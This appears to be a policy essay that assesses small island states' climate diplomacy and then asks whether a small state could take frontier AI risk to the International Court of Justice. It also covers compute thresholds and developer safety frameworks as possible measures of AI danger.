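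Reversing the overshoot also depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, equal to some eight years of current emissions, and UNEP doubts that removal on this scale is possible. Even if it were, it would not undo all the damage. In a report on overshoot, covered by Health Policy Watch, UNEP warned that for low-lying island states "the collapse of habitability has already begun". It projects that the sea will rise another five to ten centimetres by 2050, enough to double flooding across the tropical Pacific and the Indian Ocean.

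### How much of the slowdown is the islands' doing?

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections of warming under existing policies were above 3°C. They are lower now, and UNEP gave the agreement a key role in that, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). This credit doesn't necessarily extend to the islands, because UNEP was crediting the whole agreement, including the national pledges and regular reviews that larger states wanted for their own reasons. Most of that would probably have existed even if the agreement had set only a 2°C limit.

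The price of solar panels also fell by around 90% in the 2010s, largely because Chinese factories expanded to serve markets that Germany and others had begun subsidising long before Paris. In the United States, gas from fracking replaced a good deal of coal. The Brussels Times' *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (2026) reported that since Paris, renewable energy has boomed, coal and oil have grown more slowly than forecasters expected, and climate policies have cut emissions in many places. Nobody can know for certain how much of this would have happened without the islands.

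The small island states can be credited with part of the slowdown only if the lower limit made some government set a tighter target than it otherwise would have, and that target then changed the country's emissions. There is fairly good evidence that the first happened in Britain. In October 2018, a week after the IPCC published its report on 1.5°C, British ministers asked their official advisers whether the country's target was still adequate. The following June, parliament replaced the target of an 80% cut by 2050 with net zero by 2050. The IPCC's date for net zero carbon dioxide was around 2050 for a 1.5°C limit and around 2070 for a 2°C limit, so the choice of limit made a real difference to the advice.

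The second step is weaker even in Britain. The country had been closing coal plants for years under its older target, and later governments have argued over how quickly to do the rest. Britain also produces only about 1% of global emissions. The same argument applies to the European Union, which is larger, but not to the United States, whose emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

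### Four conferences

Since 2023 the islands have spent much of each COP defending what they had already won against governments trying to weaken it. The consensus rule ought to help the islands do this.

Before the climate conference in Dubai adopted its main decision in December 2023, Cedric Schuster of Samoa, the chair of AOSIS, vowed that the islands would not sign their "death certificate" by accepting a text without strong commitments to phase out fossil fuels. The decision instead called on countries to transition away from fossil fuels, a wording that oil producers could accept, and AOSIS found a "litany of loopholes" in it. The conference president declared the decision adopted while the AOSIS negotiators were still outside the hall, settling their common position. Anne Rasmussen, the group's lead negotiator, said she was confused that the conference had approved it without the islands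 in the room, The Conversation reported. Other delegates gave her a standing ovation, but the decision did not change.

She could have disputed it formally, but the islands would then have risked blame for blocking the first COP decision to call for a move away from fossil fuels. The episode also showed a drawback of working as a bloc, since 39 countries need time to agree on a position and a COP president in a hurry may not wait for them.

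A year later, in Baku, the dispute was about money. Developing countries wanted $1.3 trillion a year in climate finance, including a guaranteed minimum of $39 billion for the islands. On the last Saturday, AOSIS and the least developed countries walked out of a meeting because they felt nobody was listening to them. They came back, and early on Sunday the conference agreed that developed countries would lead in raising at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with no guaranteed minimum for the islands. The previous draft had offered $250 billion, but developed countries were already moving to $300 billion on Saturday, so the walkout may have added little. Negotiators also knew that the islands needed the money more than the donors needed an agreement.

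In Belém in November 2025, more than 80 countries, including the Marshall Islands, backed a plan to move away from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia, Russia and others opposed it, and the main decision did not mention fossil fuels by name. The islands did get a call to triple adaptation finance by 2035, along with the "Belém Mission to 1.5", a year of consultations due to end in a report. In its contribution, AOSIS (2026) asked for practical initiatives with deadlines and named actors, and for senior officials to press governments that had not submitted national plans. It also argued that failing to submit a plan in line with 1.5°C could be an internationally wrongful act, citing the 2025 climate opinion of the International Court of Justice. Thirty small island states had submitted new plans by then.

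### Blocking the Antalya Pact

In Antalya in November 2026, the islands helped block the main text, an overall decision called the Antalya Pact. The Turkish presidency and Australia, which led the negotiations, had drafted it. The final draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C and that governments needed to keep the overshoot small and short. It did not mention fossil fuels but referred to carbon capture and storage, which opponents feared would justify continued production, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

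Global Voices' *COP 31 was a flop* (2026) reported that nearly 40 countries objected, including the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Belize, Panama, Norway, Canada, Britain and the European Union. The conference closed almost 50 hours late without adopting the pact. For once the islands' objection held, because powerful countries objected too. A conference president could hardly overrule the European Union as Mexico's had overruled Bolivia in 2010.

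Accounts differ sharply on who was responsible for the pact's collapse. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its faults. They write for the Third World Network, which usually sides with developing countries against the EU. Sources in the Turkish presidency gave a similar account in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, saying that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions and that the EU had then raised objections about trade. The presidency had reason to blame someone else, because its main text had failed. The EU maintained that it could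 not support a text that ignored the role of fossil fuels and weakened earlier commitments.

AOSIS was not entirely united. In its closing statement, it said that "many" of its members could not support the pact, which suggests that some could have. It listed six things that were missing from the text or not clear enough, including the transition away from fossil fuels, a process for tripling adaptation finance and recognition of the court's opinion, according to ABC Color's *Pequeños Estados insulares expresan decepción con la COP31* (2026). AOSIS still wanted to rescue parts of the draft before the end of 2027.

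Blocking the pact meant that the promise from Belém to triple adaptation finance still has no agreed baseline, so donors and recipients can't tell how much money triple would be. Governments did agree on 36 other agenda items, including a work programme on finance and new arrangements for the Adaptation Fund, but none of them introduced a limit on fossil fuels.

Some islands are seeking a separate treaty on phasing out fossil fuels, which Pacific islands proposed in 2015. In Antalya, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines joined the group working on it, along with Ghana, Guatemala, Kenya and Panama. The group now has 30 countries, according to Global Voices. Like the islands' draft protocol of 1994, the treaty would not bind countries that stayed out.

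### Words or policy?

People who rate the islands' influence highly argue that they changed what governments can respectably propose. Wilkinson and Gmeiner credit AOSIS with shaping some of the most important climate agreements of recent decades, including the 1.5°C target. On this view, a treaty target affects policy slowly, through the people who have to answer to it. Officials measure national plans against it, journalists ask ministers about it, and investors start to wonder how long a coal plant will run. The European Union's behaviour fits this view fairly well. It preferred a 2°C limit in 2009, but in 2026 it stood with the Marshall Islands in giving up an entire agreement because the text was too soft on fossil fuels.

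Those who doubt that the small island states changed much can cite nearly every measurable outcome, from emissions to the loss and damage fund's payments. They argue that large emitters conceded wording because it required little of them and left them in control of how much fossil fuel they extracted and burned. At the Dubai talks, Saudi Arabia could accept a "transition" away from fossil fuels because the text set no start date.

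These readings mostly concern different governments, so they conflict less than they seem to. The 1.5°C limit gave governments that already wanted to cut emissions a stricter target and a better argument at home, and Britain's 2019 law is a fair example. There is little sign that it moved governments that did not want to act. Countries with such governments account for a large share of emissions, so the sceptics have the better case on total emissions, which determine how high the sea rises around Tuvalu.

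Embarrassing a government also depends on its willingness to stay and listen. Bishop and colleagues argue that small islands owe much of their success to an international order that was more favourable to them than people usually admit. Its basic norms are legal equality between states, non-interference in each other's affairs, and the right of each state to development. These norms left small islands free to choose their own policies and gave them a seat beside countries thousands of times larger. By the mid-2010s, many international organisations had staff and programmes devoted to small island developing states, which Bishop and colleagues consider a remarkable achievement for the countries that mainstream theory would expect to matter least.

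Bishop and colleagues also think the international order has been under strain since the late 2000s from rivalry between great powers, a backlash against globalisation and climate change. The islands now find it harder to use their special status to get money. For example, they helped to develop a UN index of vulnerability to show that a country can be fairly rich per person and still lose a year's income to one hurricane. Bishop and colleagues found that the index had not yet changed the politics of who gets cheap loans and aid. They advise island leaders to defend the existing order and improve it, since the alternatives would probably be worse for them.

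That seems sound advice, but the same norms protect the large emitters. India invoked the right to development when it resisted limits on its own emissions, and non-interference means that no conference can order Saudi Arabia to close an oil field. Any country can also leave the Paris Agreement by giving a year's notice. The United States, the second-largest emitter, has now done so twice, and it was absent from Antalya.

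## Can a small state bring frontier AI risk before an international court?

A small state could probably get a question about frontier AI to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the main court of the United Nations, through the General Assembly. It has almost no chance of suing the United States or China, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. The ICJ decides what customary international law requires when a state or a UN body brings it a case. Customary law consists of unwritten rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law, and it binds the United States even if the country leaves the Paris Agreement.

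### The Marshall Islands' suits

The Marshall Islands has tried suing much stronger states. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the Marshallese government filed cases at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states, arguing that they had failed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The International Court of Justice can hear a suit only if both states consent. When the Marshall Islands sued the nine nuclear-armed states over disarmament in 2014, Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance for most disputes. The other six, including the United States and China, had not, and the cases against them did not proceed.

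In October 2016 the judges dismissed the three remaining cases without considering whether any of the governments had failed to negotiate. A court needs a dispute to settle, and the majority found that none existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because nothing showed that the three governments knew, or must have known, that it accused them of breaking the law. Two months before filing, the country's delegate had told a conference in Mexico that the nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their legal obligations, but the majority considered this too general. The vote was nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the Court's president, Ronny Abraham, cast the deciding vote.

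A small state that suffers damage from an AI agent can easily avoid this mistake by writing to the developer's home government, naming the duty it believes that government has breached, and filing a case only after a refusal or a long silence.

Consent is much harder to get. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it over its support for rebels there, and China has never replaced the acceptance it cancelled in 1972. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, still accepts the Court's jurisdiction, but not for disputes with current or former members of the Commonwealth. That rules out suits by Fiji, Tuvalu, Vanuatu and most of the English-speaking Caribbean. In 2017, a few months after the tied vote, Britain also excluded most claims about nuclear weapons. It could exclude claims about AI too if a suit looked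 likely.

### From Port Vila to The Hague

The ICJ can give an advisory opinion, which is a non-binding answer to a legal question, without the consent of the states most affected. The General Assembly may ask any legal question, but UN agencies may ask only about matters within their own work. In 1996 the judges refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about nuclear weapons because it fell outside the agency's work.

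The climate opinion began with 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Port Vila, Vanuatu. In 2019 they started lobbying Pacific governments to take climate change to the ICJ, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN Backs Landmark ICJ Climate Crisis Ruling Defying US and Petrostates*. Vanuatu took up the idea in 2021 and spent 18 months gathering support. As the vote approached, the country was in a six-month state of emergency after two cyclones in one week, and officials expected the damage to reach half of its annual economic output, according to Axios' *Tiny island nation takes climate change to The Hague* (2023).

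On 29 March 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted the request for an advisory opinion on climate change by consensus, with 132 co-sponsors. The United States warned that going to court would probably "accentuate disagreements", and China did not answer Vanuatu's invitation to co-sponsor, but neither opposed the request, according to International Intrigue's *UN brings climate change to the world court*. Both had little to lose by letting it through, because the question concerned all states' obligations and neither government would have to obey the answer.

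In the hearings of December 2024, the judges heard 96 states and 11 international organisations, more than in any earlier advisory case. Only states and certain international organisations may address the Court, but Robb and Prasad argue in *Both a ‘Global’ and an ‘International’ Court of Justice* that the proceedings were somewhat more than a conversation among governments. Vishal Prasad himself, for example, directed the students' organisation and appeared in The Hague as part of the delegation of the Pacific Community, a regional development body. AI safety researchers could appear before the Court in the same way if a small state put them on its delegation.

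Other islands had meanwhile found a shorter route that didn't require a vote in the General Assembly. In 2021 Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu signed a treaty that created the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law and let it request opinions from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. The commission sent its question in December 2022, and the tribunal answered in May 2024. The commission then relied on that answer in its arguments before the ICJ, according to Dialogue Earth's *Small islands sound the climate crisis alarm before the highest court*.

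This route would be of little use for AI, because the tribunal deals with the law of the sea. It might hear a case about an AI agent that disabled ships or undersea cables, but it could hardly hear one about a chatbot that helped someone make a biological weapon.

### What the judges held

The law of the sea tribunal held that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the marine environment. States that have joined the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control them. The standard is due diligence, or reasonable care, which the tribunal called stringent for emissions. It said due diligence matters particularly where private companies carry out most of the activity. The commission had asked about states' obligations, not compensation, so the tribunal did not rule on who had caused what damage.

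In July 2025, the ICJ held unanimously that customary law obliges every state to use all means at its disposal to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm to the climate (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). How much care a state must take depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, taken together. Countries outside the climate treaties have this duty too, and they must be able to show that their policies meet it.

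Some governments had argued that they were not responsible for emissions by private companies. The judges answered that a state has to regulate the companies within its jurisdiction and is responsible for any failure to do so, so nobody needs to show that an oil company acted on the government's behalf.

The judges found that a state can break its duty even if no damage follows, but that an injured state can win compensation only by showing a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. They conceded that this link is weaker for climate change than for a local source of pollution, but they thought a court could establish it case by case. They accepted neither the claim by some participants that nobody could ever prove which country's emissions had caused a given loss, nor the request by others that the Court presume causation.

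In *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, Brunnée, a scholar of international environmental law, praised the opinion as robust. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave its own opinion on climate change the same month. The South Centre's *The Role of Advisory Opinions in Shaping International Climate Change Law* (2025) suggests that the three opinions strengthen one another.

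### What states did with the opinion

In early 2026 Vanuatu returned to the General Assembly with a resolution to endorse the ICJ's opinion and follow it up. Drilled reported that more than 100 states took part in Vanuatu's consultations on the draft, and that some large emitters used them to reopen arguments they had lost at the ICJ.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against it, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*. The resolution calls on governments to align their policies with their legal obligations, including by regulating fossil fuel companies, and asks the UN Secretary-General for a report in 2027 (Greenpeace, 2026). Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) welcomed the resolution but called it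 flawed because the follow-up may not assess whether countries are complying or determine who is responsible for harm.

The United States did not block the request for a climate opinion in 2023, but it voted against following up on the court's answer. Other governments that might dislike a ruling on AI will have noticed how a seemingly harmless request turned out, so an AI request would probably face more resistance from the start.

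### Counting the votes

The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly for important questions, such as recommendations on peace and security, and a simple majority for most others. Only votes for and against count. If all 193 members voted yes or no, a simple majority would be 97 votes and a two-thirds majority would be 129.

In practice, a simple majority has been enough for the Assembly to request an advisory opinion. In 1994 it requested one on nuclear weapons with only 64% of the votes cast in favor. Opponents can still propose that the Assembly treat a request as an important question, but that proposal needs a simple majority to pass.

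A simple majority of the full Assembly is 97 votes, and two thirds is 129. The Forum of Small States has 108 members, enough for a simple majority but not for two thirds. AOSIS has 37 votes, too few for either. Only about five UN members belong to AOSIS and not to the Forum, so the two groups together would have about 113 votes, still short of two thirds.

Abstentions lower both thresholds a good deal, as past votes show.

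| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Simple majority needed | Two thirds would have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request on nuclear weapons, 1994 | 78 | 43 | 38 | 61 | 81 |
| Request on Kosovo's independence, 2008 | 77 | 6 | 74 | 42 | 56 |
| Request on the Chagos Islands, 2017 | 94 | 15 | 65 | 55 | 73 |
| Appointment of the AI Panel, 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 60 | 80 |
| Follow-up to the climate opinion, 2026 | 141 | 8 | 28 | 75 | 100 |

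None of the three requests in the table received 97 votes. A government that doesn't want to anger Washington can therefore help by abstaining, and a small state gathering support for an AI question might do better to ask some countries to abstain than to vote yes.

The Forum is weaker than its numbers make it look, because its members don't vote as a bloc, as Paraguay and Tunisia showed over the AI Panel. On an AI question, European members would try to agree on a position with the rest of the EU, and Bahrain, which hosts an Amazon cloud region, might not want to vote for anything aimed at American technology companies.

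Vanuatu didn't build its coalition from the Forum either. Its 12 partners on the 2026 resolution, listed in the Government of Vanuatu's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026), included Singapore and at least four much larger countries outside the Forum: Colombia, Kenya, the Netherlands and the Philippines. An AI coalition would need similar variety, but it would have to start without a group like AOSIS that already agreed on the problem.

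### Applying the duty to a developer

The duty to prevent transboundary harm has mostly concerned the environment. It goes back to an arbitration between the United States and Canada that ended in 1941. The United States complained that fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in Canada, were damaging farms and forests in Washington State. The arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state.

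An AI case would need a somewhat broader version of this rule. In 1949 the ICJ found Albania responsible after British warships hit mines in its waters, because a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate another state's rights. That principle covers more than pollution, but governments disagree about how far it binds them when the harm comes from computers.

Suppose an AI agent run by a Californian company disables the port's computers in Suva, Fiji's capital, and food and fuel imports stop for two weeks. Fiji would want to show that the United States had failed in its duty.

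#### Control by the home state

This is the easiest part for Fiji. The United States can regulate a company with its headquarters, staff and data centres in California. Under the reasoning the judges applied to climate change, Fiji would have to show only that the American government had failed to regulate the company properly, not that the company had acted on the government's behalf.

Control is less clear if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone with suitable hardware to run it, because someone in a third country could have run the agent. Fiji might complain that the United States had allowed the release, but the third country would have had more control over the attack itself.

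#### Foreseeability

Fiji would also need to show that the American government knew of the risk or should have known. For cyber-attacks by agents, Fiji could cite the Australian breach of June 2026 and the attempted attacks on American government websites. A court would probably find that any government following the news could have foreseen another attack.

A case about loss of human control over a far more capable AI system would be harder to make, because researchers disagree about how likely that is. But in the climate opinion, the judges adopted an earlier ruling that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, so neither could easily claim to be unaware of the danger.

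The judges relied heavily on the IPCC, whose summaries governments approve line by line. A government can hardly dismiss findings that its own officials approved. The UN's AI Panel has published only one annual report so far. Governments don't approve its text, so the United States can more easily reject its findings.

#### Seriousness

The harm must be significant. Two weeks without food imports would surely qualify, while the Australian breach probably would not.

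In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew up articles on preventing transboundary harm. They cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm, so they suit catastrophic AI risk well. But they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. Harm from an engineered pathogen would clearly qualify, but harm from a port software failure might not, even if shops ran out of rice.

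#### Reasonable care

Most of the argument would be about what the United States should have done. The ICJ held that due diligence requires states to have laws and administrative procedures, and to enforce them vigilantly enough that they work. States must also assess the risks of major projects and sometimes notify and consult other countries beforehand. The court expects more from states with more money and expertise, so it would hold the United States to a stricter standard than Fiji.

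Fiji could argue that American rules on AI are weak. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and that in 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. On climate change, the judges said that a state can't treat its efforts as "entirely voluntary" and beyond scrutiny.

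The United States would reply that it does take care. California passed a narrower transparency law for frontier developers in 2025, companies test their models, and OpenAI paused training after its own incidents. Its lawyers could also ask which rule of international law required anything more. Fiji's strongest argument may be about notification, since it is hard to call a system careful if a foreign government learns of a breach as late as Australia's did.

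#### Causation

As with climate change, Fiji could show that the United States had broken its duty without proving causation, but it would have to prove causation to win compensation. This would be easier in some respects than in a climate case, because an AI agent's actions leave records on particular machines, while emissions from every country mix in the air. However, the developer holds many of those records, and Fiji might be unable to get them.

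A pathogen would be harder to trace to a developer. Investigators would have to show that the attacker used the model, that it provided something he could not have found elsewhere, and that this made a difference. The company's work would also have led to the deaths only through someone else's deliberate crime.

Before any such harm occurs, small states might not have standing to bring a case. The judges let every state object to breaches of climate obligations because all states share an interest in the atmosphere and the high seas. An American company's models are not a shared resource in that sense, so other governments might have to wait until one of them was hurt. An advisory opinion does not require that a state has been harmed, which is a good reason to prefer one.

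### A question the Assembly could ask

Published proposals for an ICJ opinion on frontier AI are hard to find, and no government appears to have proposed one. Druzin and colleagues come fairly close by arguing that states already have an international obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this obligation on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm.

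They wrote before the climate opinion, which only partly supports their argument. The judges treated precaution as a guide to how much care a state must take, rather than as a separate source of obligations. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's territory or jurisdiction, so they give someone in Fiji a rather weak claim against the United States. The duty to prevent harm to other states is a better basis for a case.

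Vanuatu's question, set out in the International Court of Justice's *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023), offers a model for the wording. A version for AI could read:

> What are the obligations of States under international law to regulate the development and use of highly capable general-purpose artificial intelligence by public and private operators within their jurisdiction or control, so as to prevent significant harm to other States, and to notify any State that has been or may be harmed by such systems?

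This wording of the question names no country and doesn't mention extinction, so a judge could answer it without deciding how likely extinction is. The part about notification is based on events that have already happened.

It also omits the second half of Vanuatu's request, which asked about the legal consequences for states that had harmed small islands and other vulnerable countries. The judges answered that half only in general terms. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf objected that they had reformulated the question instead of interpreting it, and Papadaki (2026) also doubts that they followed the Assembly's wording and intent. A question aimed at the home states of OpenAI and DeepSeek would probably get a similar answer and would also lose votes.

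### Testing the question

The United States would probably object that the harm is speculative. That alone would not stop the judges from answering, since they decline only for "compelling reasons" and have accepted abstract questions before. But it could make their answer much weaker. By 2025 climate change was already flooding coasts, and no major participant disputed the basic science. On AI, the judges would have to rely on small incidents and disputed forecasts, and some might say only that states should keep the risk under review.

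Opponents could also say that no treaty sets a standard for frontier AI. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is binding, but Druzin and colleagues note that it does not address extinction. Customary duties can exist without a treaty, and the ICJ held that non-binding standards can help show what due diligence requires. The judges might look at the promises companies made in Seoul or the tests developers already run before release.

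The judges had far more to work with on climate change than they would on AI: three treaties, decades of conference decisions and an agreed temperature goal. They insist in the United Nations text of the opinion that the Court "states the existing law and does not legislate," so they would be unlikely to invent a limit on computing power or a licensing system. The most a small state could reasonably hope for is a finding that governments must regulate their developers, assess the risks of their most capable models and warn other countries of incidents.

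The court might also give an answer that weakens small states' position. In 1996 it split seven to seven on nuclear weapons. By the president's casting vote, it said it could not conclude whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake, and nuclear-armed states have relied on that passage ever since. If the court said that international law places no definite obligations on the home states of AI developers, American diplomats could quote it at every later meeting.

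Another drawback is that the process is slow. The ICJ took nearly 28 months to answer the climate question, after Vanuatu had spent 18 months on diplomacy. At the same pace, a small state that started now would get an opinion in the second half of 2030. Several generations of models would come out in the meantime, though general wording would age better than a definition tied to today's models.

Most importantly, an advisory opinion is not binding. In the 1996 case, the judges also found unanimously that states must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. Thirty years later, the nuclear-armed states still have their weapons, and the Marshall Islands could not get a court to consider whether those states had tried to negotiate.

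Mauritius did better with the Chagos Islands, which Britain separated from it in 1965, before its independence. It could not sue Britain without Britain's consent because both belong to the Commonwealth, so it got the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the ICJ. In 2019 the court advised, by 13 votes to 1, that Britain should end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. Britain first dismissed the opinion as non-binding and ignored the Assembly's six-month deadline to withdraw. But in May 2025 it signed a treaty to hand over sovereignty while keeping the military base on Diego Garcia, partly because its officials feared that further rulings would put the base at risk. The treaty then met opposition in London and Washington.

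In the Chagos case, Mauritius had a clear demand, and the judges could tell Britain exactly what to do. On frontier AI, they would probably tell the United States to take reasonable care, and the United States would reply that it already does.

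## Do the conditions that helped the islands exist for frontier AI?

Eight conditions helped the small island states in the climate talks. Only one, expertise that a small delegation can borrow, clearly holds for frontier AI. Four hold in part and three are missing. The missing conditions include an agreed measure of danger and a single demand. The islands could hardly have campaigned for 1.5°C without these two.

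| Condition | In the climate talks | For frontier AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal forum that needs consent | COP decisions by consensus | Partial | Every state has a seat at the UN, but large states want nothing there that others could withhold |
| Agreed measure of danger | Degrees of warming | Absent | The measure that outsiders can check most easily says little about harm |
| Distinctive exposure | Atolls that the sea may cover | Partial | Small states did not build frontier AI, but a catastrophe would reach everyone |
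| One shared demand | A 1.5°C limit | Absent | Some small states want limits on developers and others want their investment |
| Allies among larger states | Poor countries and, later, the EU | Partial | Many countries depend on foreign AI, but few put frontier risk first |
| Expertise to borrow | Lawyers and climate scientists | Present | Researchers and draft treaties are available, though developers hold much of the evidence |
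| Governments that control the activity | National laws on fuel, power and forests | Partial | Governments could regulate developers, but companies still make most decisions |
| Enough time | 25 years from AOSIS to Paris | Probably absent | Some forecasts leave two to seven years |

### A forum with little to withhold

An island state's objection carried weight at a COP because large states wanted an agreement and needed other countries' consent to get it.

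The UN's talks on AI are open to every state, but they have not yet produced anything that needs every state's consent. The Global Dialogue makes no decisions, and the General Assembly can outvote an objector. Majority voting helped small states when the United States opposed the UN's scientific panel, but it gives them nothing to bargain with. If Nauru refused to join a statement on frontier AI, neither the United States nor China would lose anything it wanted.

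In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described the existing venues for talks among developers, governments and scientists as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and suggested a permanent UN platform as one promising option. But neither the Panel nor the Dialogue is allowed to deal with military AI, which may be what the United States and China most need to discuss.

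### Why governments could negotiate a temperature

Research groups in several countries calculate the average global temperature from thermometers on land, ships and buoys, and they publish their data, so no government or oil company controls the measurement. Carbon dioxide is the main cause of warming, and every trillion tonnes that people emit raises the temperature by roughly 0.45°C. Scientists can therefore calculate how much countries can still emit under a given temperature limit. They can also estimate what another half degree would do to reefs and coasts. A degree will also be the same size in 2050 as it was in 1990.

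Even so, 1.5°C is not a natural boundary. Reefs also die at lower temperatures, and governments were choosing between two round numbers, 1.5°C and 2°C. A measure of AI danger could be imperfect too, but outsiders would have to be able to check it, it would need some known relation to harm, and its meaning would have to stay much the same from the time countries negotiated a treaty until they ratified it.

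### Counting computation

The nearest equivalent to a temperature scale is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps such as a multiplication. Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (ten million billion billion) poses a systemic risk, and its developer then has extra duties.

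Training compute is fairly easy to check. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), there are reasonably authoritative ways to measure it, developers can estimate it before they build a model, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. But the California report advises against using compute alone, because image and language models need very different amounts and compute doesn't measure how many people will use a model or for what.

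A compute limit also becomes less effective over time, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need 10^24 in about two years at the lower rate, or in less than seven months at the higher rate. Negotiators would therefore have to keep lowering the limit to preserve its effect.

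Developers can also make a model more capable after training. A finished model can spend longer reasoning about a problem, or produce many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that with such methods, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform as well as one trained with 10^26 without them, and that no existing compute threshold covers the computation a model uses when it runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

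The EU's experience shows how hard it is to keep a regulatory threshold up to date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. A treaty conference with more than 190 members would probably take longer to update such a threshold.

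Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some favour well-designed thresholds, some oppose them, and others would accept them only in combination with more direct measures of risk. Proposed treaty ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). This thousandfold range is much wider than the half a degree that climate negotiators argued over.

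Still, the EU's 10^25 threshold is set in law, unlike the 20% cut in the islands' 1994 draft protocol. It would be a reasonable choice for a small state that wanted a number to put in a draft on AI.

### The developers' own thresholds

A capability threshold describes an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that should trigger stronger safeguards if a model has it. It is more closely tied to the danger than a count of calculations is. Many developers have published such thresholds in safety frameworks since the Seoul summit of 2024.

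*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks of three leading companies and finds that they differ a good deal. For cyber-attacks, Google DeepMind considers whether a model would add harm on a severe scale, while OpenAI considers what the model can do. OpenAI's "High" level includes automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and its "Critical" level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold.

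Anthropic has no threshold for cyber abilities. An earlier version of its policy put off defining one, and the February 2026 version dropped the category, though the company still tests for these abilities.

The companies often run tests privately, so outsiders can't easily tell when a model has crossed a threshold. The thresholds are also loosely worded. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that "meaningful uplift", a phrase companies use for help with biological weapons, identifies a real concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has published a universally accepted set of thresholds, although governments made that a goal in Seoul.

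For a negotiator from Fiji, this is rather as if each oil company had its own definition of dangerous warming and its own thermometer.

### A number for acceptable harm

Some dangerous industries have numerical limits on risk. American nuclear regulators, for instance, aim for less than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of running a reactor. AI developers seldom set such limits.

Anterola and colleagues try to derive them. For each kind of attack, they multiply the expected number of attempts in a year (N) by the chance that one succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h):

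E[H] = N × P × h

Suppose criminals try 10,000 attacks a year, one in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected harm rises to $400 million, and the model accounts for the extra $300 million. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, less than 1 for restricted access, and potentially more than 1 if anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

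The method would let governments compare companies, but the inputs are weak. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the values themselves and say they are only illustrative. Even the cost of cybercrime without AI is very uncertain. One estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. For biological weapons, there was too little evidence to support any number. For AI systems that do AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose watching for an abrupt change in the rate of progress instead of estimating harm.

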